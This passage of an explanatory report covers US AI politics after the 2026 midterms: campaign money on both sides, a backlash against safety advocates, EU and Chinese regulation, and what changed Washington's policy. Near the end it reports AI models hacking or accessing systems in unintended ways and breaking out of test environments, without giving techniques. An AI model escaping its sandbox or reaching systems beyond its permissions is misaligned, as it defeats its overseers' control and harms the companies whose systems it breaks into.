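Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but voters had many other issues to judge, so the result doesn't show that AI was the reason. Politicians in both parties do treat AI as an issue that could decide the next election. Hashim and colleagues summarise two articles that their newsletter, Transformer, published a month after the midterms. In one, Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters are asking for. In the other, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran wants his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Transformer's poll found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, though a poll about one issue can't show whether that issue would decide anyone's vote.

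Both sides raised large sums. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to support candidates who favour safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The AI industry is therefore divided within itself, as well as at odds with its critics.

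Transformer expects AI campaign spending to be far higher in 2028 than in the midterms. A list of winners can't show how much the money achieved in November. Campaign groups often back likely winners, and a swing to the Democrats would have improved the record of any group that had backed many of them, whatever voters thought about AI safety.

### The backlash against safety advocates

Jacob Coxon's resignation also set off a campaign against people who warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of AI safety grew, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR. All nine lines of attack became much more common immediately after the resignation.

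Each side questions the other's funding and connections. Critics say rich donors and AI companies are paying for a scare that would bring in left-wing policies or protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Johnston replies that the loudest critics have links to the industry or the White House, naming Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the podcast *All-In*. He accepts that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve scrutiny.

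Johnston writes as an advocate of regulation, and his method can't fully support his suspicion of a coordinated campaign. He searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so he was bound to find many. A post as widely viewed as Coxon's would also provoke a burst of hostile replies even if nobody organised them. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. But he is right that tracing the money can't resolve the dispute about AI, because both sides have backers with a stake in the outcome.

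### Does the same split exist in Europe and China?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both sets of worries. Much of it covers uses such as hiring and policing, where the reformers already see harm. It also sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill. The code of practice that Bengio helped to draft lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Europeans have argued mainly about competitiveness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's rules after companies complained about the burden.

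China's government regulates AI heavily, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the dispute between doomers and sceptics. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the state and ensure their answers reflect "core socialist values". In a 2025 safety framework, officials also warned that people could lose control of AI, while the government was pushing to spread the technology through the whole economy. Officials present control and speed as parts of one programme, and China has no open contest between doomers and sceptics like the American one. Trump ignores China's existing guardrails when he argues that guardrails would only help China.

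### What caused the change in Washington?

The level of public concern about AI can't account for all the recent changes in US policy. Pew's measure of concern hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, and was no higher at the end. In that time Biden imposed reporting rules, Trump scrapped them, and Congress began writing stricter ones. Public attention may matter more, because politicians notice what voters are thinking about even when voters haven't changed their minds. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year.

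The influence of incidents is easier to trace. The signatories agreed that their models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways, shortly after three of them disclosed such cases. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cites both recent incidents and experts' warnings. But incidents can't be the whole explanation, because Trahan and Obernolte published their first draft in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

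Lobbying probably affected the details more than the timing. The companies got an accord without penalties, but the industry did not get a federal law to override the states, which many of its groups had wanted most. Rivalry with China helps to explain why Trump preferred promises to legislation, but not why he changed his approach in September, since he cited China on the 14th and signed the Accord on the 29th.
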